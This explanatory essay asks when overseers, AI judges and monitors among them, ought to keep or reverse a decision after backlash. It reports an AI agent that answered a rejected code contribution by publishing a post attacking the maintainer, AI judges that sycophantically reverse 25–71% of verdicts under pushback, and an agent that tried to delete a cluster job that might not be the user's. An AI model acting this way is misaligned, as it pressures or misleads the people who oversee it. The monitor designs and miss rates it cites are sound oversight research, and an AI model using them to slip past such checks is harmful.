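# When an overseer should hold firm after an intervention provokes backlash

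## What an overseer decides when people object

An overseer checks conduct or work and has the authority to act on the result. Referees, examiners, auditors and content moderators are all overseers. An overseer can also be an institution or an AI model, and AI models now do a good deal of this work. An intervention is the action an overseer takes on a problem, such as a block, flag, failing grade, penalty, suspension or withdrawal. The people affected and their allies often object. This backlash may or may not include evidence that the overseer was wrong, and the overseer has to decide whether to keep the intervention or reverse it.

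Suppose a programmer at an online shop submits a change to the code that looks up customers' orders. An AI model that reviews every change before it goes live rejects this one as unsafe, and the programmer objects. The model rejected the change because the new lines paste whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command could read other customers' orders.

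Suppose the programmer responds only with anger, saying that the review tool is useless, that this is the third rejection in a week, and that the release is now late. Even if all of that is true, the rejection should stand, because none of it bears on whether a visitor could read someone else's orders. The release would be just as late if the code were dangerous. The complaint may still be a good reason to check how often the tool raises false alarms.

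Suppose instead that the programmer argues from the submitted code, saying that the form accepts at most twenty characters and that this is too few for an attack. That limit was already in the code when the model rejected the change, so the argument adds no new fact. It could still expose a mistake in the model's reasoning, so the model should recheck whether the limit rules out an attack. In this case the argument fails because an attack of this kind can fit into about a dozen characters, and repeating the argument more forcefully would not improve it.

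A programmer may object to a rejection by pointing to something the model could not see. For example, the programmer may say that a separate program strips out everything except digits before the text arrives, and provide the file and a test that demonstrates it. The model can check this claim by opening the file and running the test. If the filter works and no text can bypass it, the reason for the rejection no longer applies and the model should withdraw it.

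Real objections mix these ingredients, and experimenters try to separate them. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, let a model choose the better of two answers and then challenged the choice with bare doubt, with an appeal to experts who disagreed, or with reasoning in favour of one answer. They call the reasoning "evidence-based", but because the two answers stayed fixed, it is closer to the point about twenty characters than to the discovery of the filter. The appeal to experts is hard to classify, because disagreement among real experts would be some evidence, but a judge that cannot consult them has only the challenger's word.

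### Justified at the time

An intervention is justified if the information available at the time supported it, whatever happened later. In the hidden filter case, the code turned out to be harmless, but the model had no access to the filter, and rejecting the code was the sound decision given the lines it could read. A model that approved the same lines on a guess would have been lucky. Scoring overseers by outcome would reward that guess, even though guessing won't help with the next change, which may have no filter.

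When an overseer stops an action before it happens, there is often no outcome to judge the decision by. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. A user told the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic built its automatic check to block such a step because the job might belong to somebody else. The block is justified even if the agent picked the right job, because nobody had established whose job it was when the agent tried to delete it.

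Whether an intervention was justified when the overseer made it is a separate question from whether the overseer should keep it now. An overseer can get the second question wrong in two ways. Capitulation is reversing a justified intervention without evidence that warrants the reversal, as when a model approves the order-lookup change because the programmer is furious. Entrenchment is keeping an intervention once the evidence weighs against it, as when a model has opened the filter and run the test but still refuses the change. This is entrenchment even though the model's original rejection was justified.

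### The four cases

After people object to a rejection, it is either right or wrong given everything known by then, and the overseer either keeps it or reverses it.

| | Overseer keeps the rejection | Overseer reverses the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejection right on the evidence now in hand** | Unsafe code stays out | Capitulation: unsafe code goes live |
| **Rejection wrong on the evidence now in hand** | Entrenchment: safe code stays out | The overseer corrects a mistake |

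An overseer that never yields upholds all its correct rejections but also all its mistaken ones, while an overseer that always yields reverses both. Suppose an overseer rejects a hundred changes, eighty of them rightly, and people object every time. Never yielding would keep out twenty safe changes, and always yielding would let in eighty unsafe ones. Neither rule uses the content of the objections, and both change how people behave. If objecting always works, everyone will object and the review becomes a formality. If it never works, the programmer has no reason to look for the filter.

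An overseer can also make the right decision by accident. If it drops a mistaken rejection because the programmer shouted, it will do the same for the next programmer who shouts, whose code may be dangerous.

The two errors seldom cost the same. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI code reviewer that they built at OpenAI, and they put the value of reporting a possible bug as:

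P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P is a probability and C is a cost. As an invented example, suppose a data leak would waste a thousand hours of work, a false alarm would waste five, and checking would take one. The report is then worth making even if it has only a 1% chance of being correct, because 10 − 1 − 4.95 is above zero. A remark about a misspelt comment may not be worth making even when it is certainly correct.

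An overseer can use the same calculation after an objection. Evidence about the code changes P(correct), whereas anger affects only the downsides in the calculation. Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing some real bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy or slow reviewer. That is a sensible reason to set a higher bar for all findings of a certain kind, but not to drop one particular finding because its recipient is upset.

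Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. Anthropic's check on Claude Code begins with a quick filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. Alone, the filter blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second look at whatever the filter flagged reduces the harmless blocks to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%, a figure based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but then accepted something that looked like the user's consent and did not cover the action. The second look shifted the balance between the two errors even though nobody had objected at that stage.

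### AI judges and AI monitors

The reviewer in the example is an AI judge, a language model that grades, classifies or compares the work of people or other models. A judge receives an item and some criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score, label or ranking, often with an explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists three uses for judges, which are measuring how well models perform, improving them, and building data. To improve a model, developers often use the judge's scores as a reward signal, so that training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, adds classifying content in live products, such as deciding whether a post is toxic or a request is unsafe.

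A judge used in training needs to be tuned differently from one that reviews people's work. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate an over-sensitive checker in training, where the aim is to catch as many errors as possible. Their deployed reviewer must handle unclear intentions and keep the trust of the people whose work it criticises. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

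An AI monitor is an AI that watches another system's actions and can flag or stop them. Anthropic's check on Claude Code is one, and OpenAI's Auto-review, which monitors its coding agent Codex, is another. Auto-review approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the monitor, which approves 713. After the seven denials, Codex finds a safer route four times and stops to ask the user three times.

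These monitors are taking over a job that people were doing badly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In a test Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one plainly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Anthropic made the monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps.

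### Which of them hear an objection

Most AI judges never have to decide how to respond to an objection. *Jagged Judges* describes them as closed, one-shot classifiers that probably never receive pushback on a verdict. A judge that scores a benchmark or supplies a reward signal returns its verdict, and the exchange ends. But Dutta and Moharir point out that the underlying model is conversational, so anyone who builds a reply box around it can ask it to reconsider.

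The companies behind two commercial AI code reviewers collect objections, but the reviewers do not respond to them. GitHub says that people can read replies to comments by Copilot, the AI reviewer on its code-hosting site, but Copilot cannot, and that it may repeat dismissed comments on a second review. Since August 2026, authors have been able to mark a comment "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", and GitHub (2026) passes these labels to its product team. Anthropic's *Code Review* does not respond to replies either, but Anthropic counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and uses them to tune the reviewer. A single objection therefore cannot change the finding it disputes, though many objections together can change later ones. Anthropic invites a thumbs-down for findings that were "wrong or noisy", which mixes evidence of error with annoyance, whereas GitHub's labels separate "Incorrect"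 from "Won't fix".

The stakes in both products are usually low because, by default, neither reviewer can block a change. An author who disagrees can ignore the comment.

CodeRabbit, a rival product, does read replies and encourages authors to challenge its recommendations. In the worked example in CodeRabbit's *Learnings*, the reviewer suggests a way of handling errors, and the author answers that the team finds that style harder to debug. The reviewer replies "You're absolutely right" and stores the preference for future reviews. That exchange is fine because a team may choose its own style and the author knows what the team prefers. Agreeing as readily would be dangerous in the order-lookup case, where one unchecked reply could weaken later reviews as well. Teams can require an administrator to approve such preferences first, but by default they take effect immediately.

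Either the agent or its user can object to a monitor's decision, and OpenAI and Anthropic handle these objections differently. OpenAI's *Auto-review* returns each denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction not to work around it. The user can then approve one retry of that exact action. The monitor considers the approval but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action. Anthropic is stricter with the agent and removes its explanations from what the monitor reads, so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to allow an action. As a result, the monitor also misses true facts, such as where the agent found the number of the job it wants to delete. As a safeguard, three denials in a row or twenty in a session bring in a human.

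Appeals will widen the problem. *Jagged Judges* describes a hypothetical automated moderation system in which an AI judge removes a post and the person affected, or an AI acting for them, argues for its return. Human reviewers have already faced an agent that argues back. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library matplotlib, recounts closing a code change submitted by an AI agent. The project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent published a post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and later published an apology. Most of the post concerned Shambaugh's motives. Its main argument, that reviewers should look only at the quality of the code, was an objection to the policy and gave no reason to think Shambaugh had misapplied it.

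An AI judge that hears objections may give in to them because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or defer to a user beyond what the evidence supports. Training on human preferences appears to encourage this tendency. Researchers have mostly studied it in assistants, where the person being flattered also bears much of the harm. When an overseer gives in, the harm falls on others, such as the shop's customers. The nine models in *Jagged Judges* changed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) offers a way to distinguish deference from persuasion. A model answers a question and then sees a competing answer, either as a user's rebuttal or side by side with its own answer and a request to pick the more accurate one. If the model gives way to the rebuttal but prefers its own answer in the side-by-side comparison, the competing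 answer's merits cannot explain why it gave way.

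## How much an objection should count in theory

An objection should change an overseer's mind only to the extent that it helps distinguish right interventions from wrong ones, which can be calculated using probability theory. In the order-lookup case, the rejection was right if the code would let a visitor read other customers' orders, and wrong otherwise. Whether the model was justified in rejecting the code at the time is a separate question.

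Let R stand for "the rejection is right", W for "the rejection is wrong" and E for whatever the overseer has just learned. P(R | E) is the probability of R given E. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives two equations:

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / P(E)

P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) / P(E)

Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), which would be hard to estimate:

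P(R | E) / P(W | E) = [P(R) / P(W)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | W)]

The left-hand side is the odds that the rejection is right, given the evidence. It equals the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the rejection is right divided by its probability if the rejection is wrong. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. An ideal Bayesian observer would update this way, and researchers have compared language models with that standard.

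Suppose the model starts with an 80% chance that its rejection is right, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that programmers object angrily to 90% of right rejections and 95% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of an angry objection is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The odds fall to 3.79 to 1, which lowers the probability from 80% to about 79%.

Now suppose that the programmer supplies the file containing the filter and a test that passes. A passing test doesn't prove that the filter stops every attack, so this evidence might appear in 5% of the cases where the code is dangerous and 50% of those where it is safe. It is therefore ten times as likely if the rejection is wrong. If the odds that the rejection is right again start at 4 to 1, they drop to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%.

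With these figures, silence is stronger evidence than anger. Only 10% of programmers accept a right rejection quietly and 5% accept a wrong one, so silence doubles the odds that the rejection was right and raises the probability from 80% to 89%. Anger would count for more in a workplace where people seldom complained. If 20% of right rejections and 80% of wrong ones drew an objection, a complaint with no argument would lower the probability from 80% to 50%. An overseer therefore needs to know how freely people object, and can find out by reviewing old cases whose answers are now clear.

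### Keeping, reversing or checking again

The overseer still has to turn a probability into a decision, and that depends on what each mistake would cost. Let K be the cost of keeping a wrong intervention and L the cost of lifting a right one. If p is the probability that the intervention is right, keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × K and lifting it has an expected cost of p × L. Keeping is cheaper when (1 − p) × K is less than p × L, which rearranges to:

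p > K / (K + L)

If lifting a right rejection is as bad as keeping a wrong one, the overseer should keep a rejection only if its chance of being right is above one half, and so should lift one with a 29% chance. If lifting a right rejection is four times as bad as keeping a wrong one, the threshold drops to one fifth, and 29% is enough to keep the rejection even though it is probably mistaken. So it is not always entrenchment to keep an intervention that the evidence suggests is probably wrong.

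This lets a stubborn overseer defend a decision by claiming the danger is enormous. Estimating K and L before hearing the objection makes that harder.

Keeping a rejection that is probably wrong is an uncomfortable result, and the overseer can often avoid it by checking again. Suppose that K is 10 hours of work and L is 40, and that three hours of testing would settle the matter for certain. The expected costs in hours are then:

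| Chance that the rejection is right | Keep it | Reverse it | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79%, after the angry objection | 2.1 | 31.6 | 3 |
| 29%, after the passing test | 7.1 | 11.4 | 3 |

After the angry objection, the model should keep the rejection without further work, but after the passing test, it should investigate before deciding. In general, a conclusive check is worth making when p lies between c/L and 1 − c/K, where c is the total loss from making the check, including any harm from the delay, such as a late release. Here that range is 7.5% to 70%.

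The physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar pair of thresholds for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is improbable enough, treat without testing if it is probable enough, and test only in between. Medical tests can be wrong, and so can second looks at code. If the second look were right nine times in ten, whether or not the code was safe, it would still be worthwhile at 29%, because the remaining errors would waste 1.9 hours on average and the look itself would take three. But if the model began 98% sure that the code was unsafe, it would still be 84% sure after a result of "safe". It would keep the rejection either way, so the check would be wasted however little time it took.

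Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that the standard version of this model recommends too little testing. The model assumes that every test gives a yes or no, but many return a graded result, and the best cut-off for calling that result positive depends on how probable the disease was before the test. Likewise, a reviewer who can say how serious a flaw looks, and adjust the threshold accordingly, should be somewhat more willing to look again than the model recommends.

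### Why the number of objectors misleads

None of the hundred angry messages contains a fact about the code, so the overseer shouldn't count them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. If the overseer multiplied the odds by 0.95 for each one, ten messages would lower the probability from 80% to about 70%, and a hundred would lower it to about 2%.

The arithmetic goes wrong because we can multiply the ratios only if the messages are independent, meaning that once we know whether the rejection is right, one person's objection doesn't change the chance that the next person will object. Messages from people who read each other's complaints aren't independent. If one programmer posts a screenshot and 99 colleagues repeat what it shows, the overseer has roughly one report. Multiplication also magnifies any error in the ratio. The gap between 90% and 95% was a guess, and if programmers object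 equally often to right and wrong rejections, a hundred objections should have no effect.

Objectors also select themselves. The programmers whose release is late have a reason to write in, while the customers whose orders would have leaked never hear of the rejection, so they can't write to support it. The number of complaints mostly reflects how many people the intervention hurt, how much they minded and how easy it was to complain. To learn anything from that number, an overseer has to compare it with the number of complaints that correct rejections usually draw when they delay as many people. If they usually draw a hundred, then a hundred is normal and five hundred may be worth investigating.

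The number of objectors matters when each person contributes a separate observation. If three programmers who haven't spoken to one another each supply a different passing test, and each result is ten times more likely if the rejection is wrong, the odds that the rejection is right fall from 4:1 to 4:1,000. Overseers do better to group objections by what each person saw than to count them.

### When an equal disagrees

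Sometimes the objector offers no new fact but is as competent as the overseer and has studied the same material. Philosophers debate whether such disagreement is itself a reason to change one's mind. Those who hold a conciliatory view think one should often revise one's opinion substantially, while those who hold a steadfast view think one may often keep it.

The two camps disagree about whether the reasoning behind an opinion can also justify dismissing people who reject it. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), defends Independence, the principle that when I decide how seriously to take someone's disagreement about a claim, I should not rely on the reasoning that led me to my own view of that claim. Otherwise I could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that I am right and so they must be wrong. An overseer violates Independence by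 reasoning that because the code is dangerous, the programmer who calls it safe must be bluffing, and so the objection can be ignored.

Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Even most opponents of conciliation agree that each should be much less sure of their answer. But suppose the friend who got $43 had worked the sum out on paper, checked it, and repeated it several times on a reliable calculator, and the other claims to have done the same. Many people feel the first friend should then stay confident of $43, which looks like dismissing the other simply for disagreeing.

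Christensen thinks Independence still holds. Two careful people using such reliable methods would hardly ever reach different answers, so their disagreement means something odd has happened, perhaps a joke or a lapse of attention. The first friend can rule out most of those explanations for himself but not for his companion. He could have worked this out before seeing the bill, so his reasoning does not depend on the answer being $43. If the friends had used mental arithmetic, the most likely explanation would be an ordinary slip, which neither could rule out.

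The same test works for overseers. A model that only glanced at the code is like the friend doing sums in his head, and it should become less confident if an equally competent reviewer disagrees. If it instead ran the attack several times and retrieved another customer's order each time, it has a reason for confidence that it could have given before anyone objected. The 90% and 95% figures in the odds calculation also need to be independent of this dispute, so they have to come from past cases. A model that derives them from its certainty about this case is assuming what it set out to test.

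Kelly (2006) defends the steadfast reply in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. He argues that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, the mere fact that an equal disagrees does not make it irrational to keep the same belief. In another of Kelly's arguments, which Christensen discusses, two equals study evidence that in fact supports 20% confidence in a claim. One reads it correctly and arrives at 20%, while the other misreads it and arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, and the correct reading counts for no more than the mistaken one. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Kelly rejects the rule that an equal's opinion must always count as much as one's own, and proposes what he calls the total evidence view.

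Christensen answers that splitting the difference is the right response to only one piece of evidence, the fact that an equal disagrees. The person who misread the material still has reason, from the material itself, to go below 50%, so the two are not equally rational in settling there. The person who read it correctly is not at fault for being moved by the other's disagreement, even though it is misleading evidence. If Christensen is right, a good overseer will sometimes lose confidence in a correct decision because a competent colleague made a mistake. The steadfast view avoids that loss, but an overseer who has misread the evidence usually feels as sure as one who has read it correctly, and will also think the view entitles them to stand firm.

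Philosophers have not settled the matter. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) describes the reception of the conciliatory view as largely negative. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's principle and a revised version meant to avoid them. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular episode of reasoning or a whole type of reasoning. If the principle excludes only the original episode, an overseer may repeat the same check and rely on the new result, but if it excludes the type, the overseer needs a different kind of check.

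The dispute applies to fewer real objections than it might seem to. Kelly counts two people as equals only if they know the same evidence and arguments and are equally free from bias. The programmer with a late release has a stake in the answer. Even Christensen could accept that as a reason to discount a bare denial, because the stake exists whether or not the code is dangerous. But the programmer may also know far more than the model about the rest of the system. Both camps would have the model open the file rather than move its view halfway toward the programmer's.

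### Repeated appeals and finality

Even a careful overseer will occasionally reverse a correct decision, and people who can appeal as often as they like can keep trying until that happens. Suppose a programmer appeals a correct rejection up to ten times, and each appeal independently has a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The mistaken reversal then stands, because the programmer stops appealing and nobody else appeals to restore the rejection.

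Appeals also correct mistakes, but those gains shrink quickly. Suppose that 80 of 100 rejections are right, and that each appeal has a 50% chance of overturning a wrong rejection and a 5% chance of overturning a right one. If everyone who loses appeals again, the first round approves 10 safe changes and 4 unsafe ones. The second approves 5 safe changes and 3.8 unsafe ones, and the third approves 2.5 and 3.6. If blocking a safe change is as bad as approving an unsafe one, each round from the third onward does more harm than good. After ten rounds, almost all the safe changes have been approved, along with 32 unsafe ones.

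The 40% figure holds only if the appeals are independent. An overseer that always gives the same answer to the same material would reject the tenth appeal for the same reason as the first, and the risk would stay at 5%. The risk compounds only if there is some randomness, such as a different human reviewer each time or a language model whose answers vary from run to run. An overseer that keeps a record can limit the damage by treating a successful appeal after nine failures as one result out of ten.

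A finality rule deals with the problem by closing a case after a set number of appeals and reopening it only on new evidence. Many courts have such rules. The rule removes the reward for asking again and gives people a reason to present everything they have at the start. However, it harms people the overseer has wronged who have no new evidence. In the example above, closing every case after one appeal would keep out the other 76 unsafe changes, but also 10 safe ones.

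A strict rule requiring new evidence would also exclude good arguments about old facts, such as a sounder version of the point about the twenty-character limit. An overseer can allow for these by fully reviewing its reasoning once on the existing material and asking for new evidence after that. Someone must still decide what counts as new. The rule works only if people have to bring something the overseer can check, since they could invent a new assertion for every appeal.

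### Officials who fear complaints

The discussion so far has assumed that the overseer wants only to get the answer right. But overseers also have superiors, who often learn of mistakes through complaints. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows how this can lead an official to give in before anyone has objected.

In Prendergast's model, an official decides whether to grant a benefit. Half the applicants should receive it, but all of them want it. The official's information is correct with probability q, while the applicant knows the truth. A superior sometimes investigates a case and penalises the official if the decision was wrong. Investigations never reach a false conclusion and complaining takes the applicant a little effort, so nobody complains about a correct refusal. Applicants who receive the benefit by mistake don't complain either, so the only errors that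 draw complaints are wrongful refusals.

Consider an official whose information points to refusal. If the official refuses, the decision is wrong with probability 1 − q, and the applicant then complains. Let x be the share of complaints that the superior investigates. If the official grants the benefit anyway, the decision is wrong with probability q, but the superior will find out only by examining grants that nobody has complained about. Let y be the share of those that the superior examines. The official will refuse honestly only if:

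(1 − q) × x ≤ q × y

Suppose that the official is right 80% of the time and the superior investigates every complaint. An honest refusal then carries a 20% risk of a penalty. Only one grant in five is a mistake, so the superior has less reason to investigate grants. Under the simplest cost assumption that Prendergast considers, a superior who weighed each investigation on its own merits would examine 20% of grants. Granting the benefit against the evidence then has an 80% chance of being wrong and a 20% chance of being examined, which makes the risk of a penalty 16%. Under that cost assumption, the official is safer giving in at any level of accuracy below 100%.

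To restore honest refusals, the superior has to make officials fear complaints less and undeserved grants more. For this official, solving Prendergast's equations gives a best policy of investigating about 95% of complaints and 24% of grants. At those rates, the official no longer gains by giving in. The adjustment is larger for less reliable officials. When they are right only slightly more than half the time, the superior ignores about 30% of complaints, even though every complaint is correct. In the model, the superior can also make officials take longer over decisions, so that they are surer when they refuse.

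These remedies reduce capitulation but leave more mistakes in place. With the same cost assumption, Prendergast finds that superiors investigate more often overall but correct fewer errors, and that applicants receive the benefit less often. Prendergast argued in *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002) that restricting complaints can be efficient when the public wants something different from what the institution is meant to deliver. Prendergast's *Bureaucratic Responses* (2016) goes further, claiming that bureaucracies ignore their clients' most credible complaints.

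The model leaves out groundless complaints and mistaken investigations, both of which are common in practice. It also assumes that only one side can complain. Prendergast notes that a crime victim can complain when the police fail to make an arrest, and says the model fits best where the people harmed by a lenient mistake don't know about it or aren't organised. The shop's customers fit that description. Some evidence supports the fear, since arrests in Los Angeles fell after the police department began taking every complaint seriously.

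An AI reviewer tuned on user reactions, such as Anthropic's code reviewer, is in a similar position to the official. A programmer can give a thumbs-down to a false alarm but not to a bug that the reviewer never mentioned. The equivalent of Prendergast's cure would be to inspect a sample of the changes on which the reviewer made no comment.

### When yielding rewards protest

An overseer that gives in to anger also affects what people do next. In behaviour analysis, the study of how consequences shape behaviour, reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely, and extinction means ending that consequence. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a teacher who stops paying attention to tantrums that used to get it. The article defends therapy based on these principles against objections from autism rights activists,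 some of whom regard all such therapy as abuse. If a code reviewer has withdrawn rejections whenever programmers shouted, it has reinforced shouting, and standing firm from now on begins extinction.

The behaviour sometimes gets worse before it fades, a surge called an extinction burst. In *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995), Lerman and Iwata examined 113 sets of data on extinction and found a burst in 24% of them. The rate was 36% when therapists used extinction alone and 12% when they combined it with another procedure. Slocum, Williams and colleagues later found the same overall rate in a clinical sample of 108, where the bursts became smaller from session to session.

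If these results carry over to overseers, louder complaints in the first weeks of a firmer policy are weak evidence that the policy is wrong. Yielding when complaints peak would also teach people that extreme anger works where moderate anger didn't. But about three-quarters of the cases showed no burst, so an overseer can't assume that a rise in complaints is a burst. Complaints may be rising because the new policy is producing more wrong rejections.

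The gap between 36% and 12% suggests that it helps to offer people something else that works, but it comes from comparing different datasets, so the cases may have differed in other ways too. Little is known about why bursts happen, but their size seems to depend on how often the behaviour used to be rewarded and whether other rewards are available (Lambert, Hayward and colleagues, 2026, *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction*). For an overseer, the natural alternative to offer is an appeal that succeeds when it contains evidence.

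A route for raising objections has to keep working. Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, studied a treatment that teaches people an acceptable way to ask for what they want and stops rewarding destructive behaviour. When therapists rewarded the new requests less often, the destructive behaviour returned in 19 of 25 cases, sometimes at a higher level than before treatment. An appeals desk that answers promptly at first and then slows down may face a similar problem.

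All this evidence is about people with disabilities or behaviour disorders, and the percentages may be different for programmers or football players. Also, a therapist has already decided that the behaviour is unwanted, whereas an objection may be correct. An overseer that treats every objection as a habit to extinguish will keep to its decisions even when they are wrong. It needs to avoid rewarding anger while still acting on evidence, including evidence in an angry message.

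### Why experts also change their minds too little

Fear of complaints and the wish for quiet push overseers towards giving in, but concern for reputation can push them to hold firm. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who adjusts an investment as information arrives and wants to look like a fast learner. Able managers have accurate information early, so they act on it boldly and need few large corrections later. Observers therefore take a large correction as a sign that the manager's early information was poor.

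A manager who understands how observers think will therefore exaggerate at first, changing the investment more than the information warrants in order to appear well informed. Later the same manager will change it less than new information warrants, because a big change would reflect badly on the earlier choices. The manager need not be vain or self-deceived to do this, and departs from what they know the evidence supports because of what others would conclude.

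An examiner who has publicly failed a candidate is in much the same position, since colleagues will take a raised mark as a sign that the first marking was unreliable. This pressure against reversal comes after a decision, whereas the official in Prendergast's complaint model responds to pressure beforehand, by avoiding decisions that might draw a complaint. The same person can feel both pressures, and will then intervene too rarely and be too reluctant to reverse the interventions they do make.

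The two pressures also make it hard to choose what to penalise. Overseers will refuse to reverse their decisions if a superior counts every reversal as a failure, and will stop intervening if every complaint counts as one. The superior can avoid some of this by looking at what the overseer knew at each stage. For example, an examiner who raises a mark because a missing page has turned up made no error in giving the original mark, but raising a mark because of an angry phone call is an error. Telling these cases apart means reading the file, which takes more work than counting reversals.

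## Laboratory experiments on people who defend or drop a decision

The manager in Prendergast and Stole's model knowingly sticks to a decision to protect a reputation. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people behave this way, and whether they do so even when nobody is judging them. Most of the experiments study escalation of commitment, putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. Entrenchment also involves continuing after the evidence has turned against a decision, so it may have the same causes.

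### Staw's investment experiment

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw designed a task that many later studies copy, and researchers have since given it to language models. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), he asked 240 students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company had $10 million to put into one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some participants chose the division themselves and wrote a short justification, while others read that another executive had already chosen.

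The scenario then moved ahead five years. Some participants saw figures in which the chosen division had returned to profit while the other declined, and the rest saw the reverse. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked. Staw measured how much of it went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the task with 400 people recruited online in 2018. The average sums, in millions of dollars, were:

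| Who made the first choice | Results since then | Original (1976) | Replication (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Bad | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| Someone else | Bad | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Participant | Good | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else | Good | 8.35 | 9.02 |

Staw's participants gave the most money to a failing division that they had chosen themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people invested more in the hope of proving their first choice right. Rice explains the reasoning in *Escalation of commitment behaviour* (2010), a critical history of the field. Responsibility and bad results might each raise the investment for separate reasons, but Staw held that only self-justification predicts that together they will raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the original data, responsibility alone added $0.83 million to the lowest figure and bad results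 alone added $1.08 million. If the two effects had simply added up, participants with both would have invested $10.26 million, but they invested $2.81 million more than that.

The replication did not reproduce that pattern. Participants still gave more to a division they had chosen, by 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.49 in Staw's 1976 study. But they gave less to a failing division than to a recovering one, whether or not they had chosen it. Bad results cut the investment by $3.08 million among those who had made the choice and by $2.03 million among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

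Other attempts have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 Polish speakers and found no effect of responsibility. People put more money into whichever division was doing better. The researchers left out the written justification, and omitting it may have made the first choice feel less like the participant's own. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, ran only the condition that had produced Staw's $13.07 million and saw no escalation. According to Ziegler, Soucek and Moser (2025), in *When Having Free Choice Is Harmful*, the effect of having made the first choice is unreliable when people decide repeatedly.

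The supporting evidence includes a game played with real money, which is rare in a field where most experiments use imaginary companies. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* used a task modelled on poker, and in all three of its experiments people were more likely to keep investing when they had made the earlier decisions themselves.

People who made a decision may stick with it mainly because they preferred that option from the start. Someone who picks the consumer division probably thinks it the better investment, whereas someone who inherits that choice may have preferred the industrial one. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) separated the effect of preference from that of responsibility in two experiments. Participants who had inherited a choice they agreed with reinvested about as much as those who had made it, and responsibility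 had no further effect once the researchers controlled for preference. On this account, an examiner who refuses to raise a mark may be acting on reasons they still find convincing rather than protecting their pride, and a colleague who shared those reasons would be just as hard to persuade.

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation. They found strong evidence that people persist more when they have already spent money and time, and support for several distinct causes, including self-justification and concern for reputation. They also criticized researchers for concentrating on the project and the psychology of the individual while neglecting social causes, which would include pressure from people who object.

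### When opposition hardens a decision

Fox and Staw's *The Trapped Administrator* (1979) was an exception to that neglect, and of these experiments it comes closest to the situation of an overseer facing backlash. Fox and Staw were responding to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments, keeping those that worked and dropping the rest. They doubted that officials could do this, because an official who has pushed a policy through against opposition, and whose job depends on it, may lose more by admitting failure than by carrying on.

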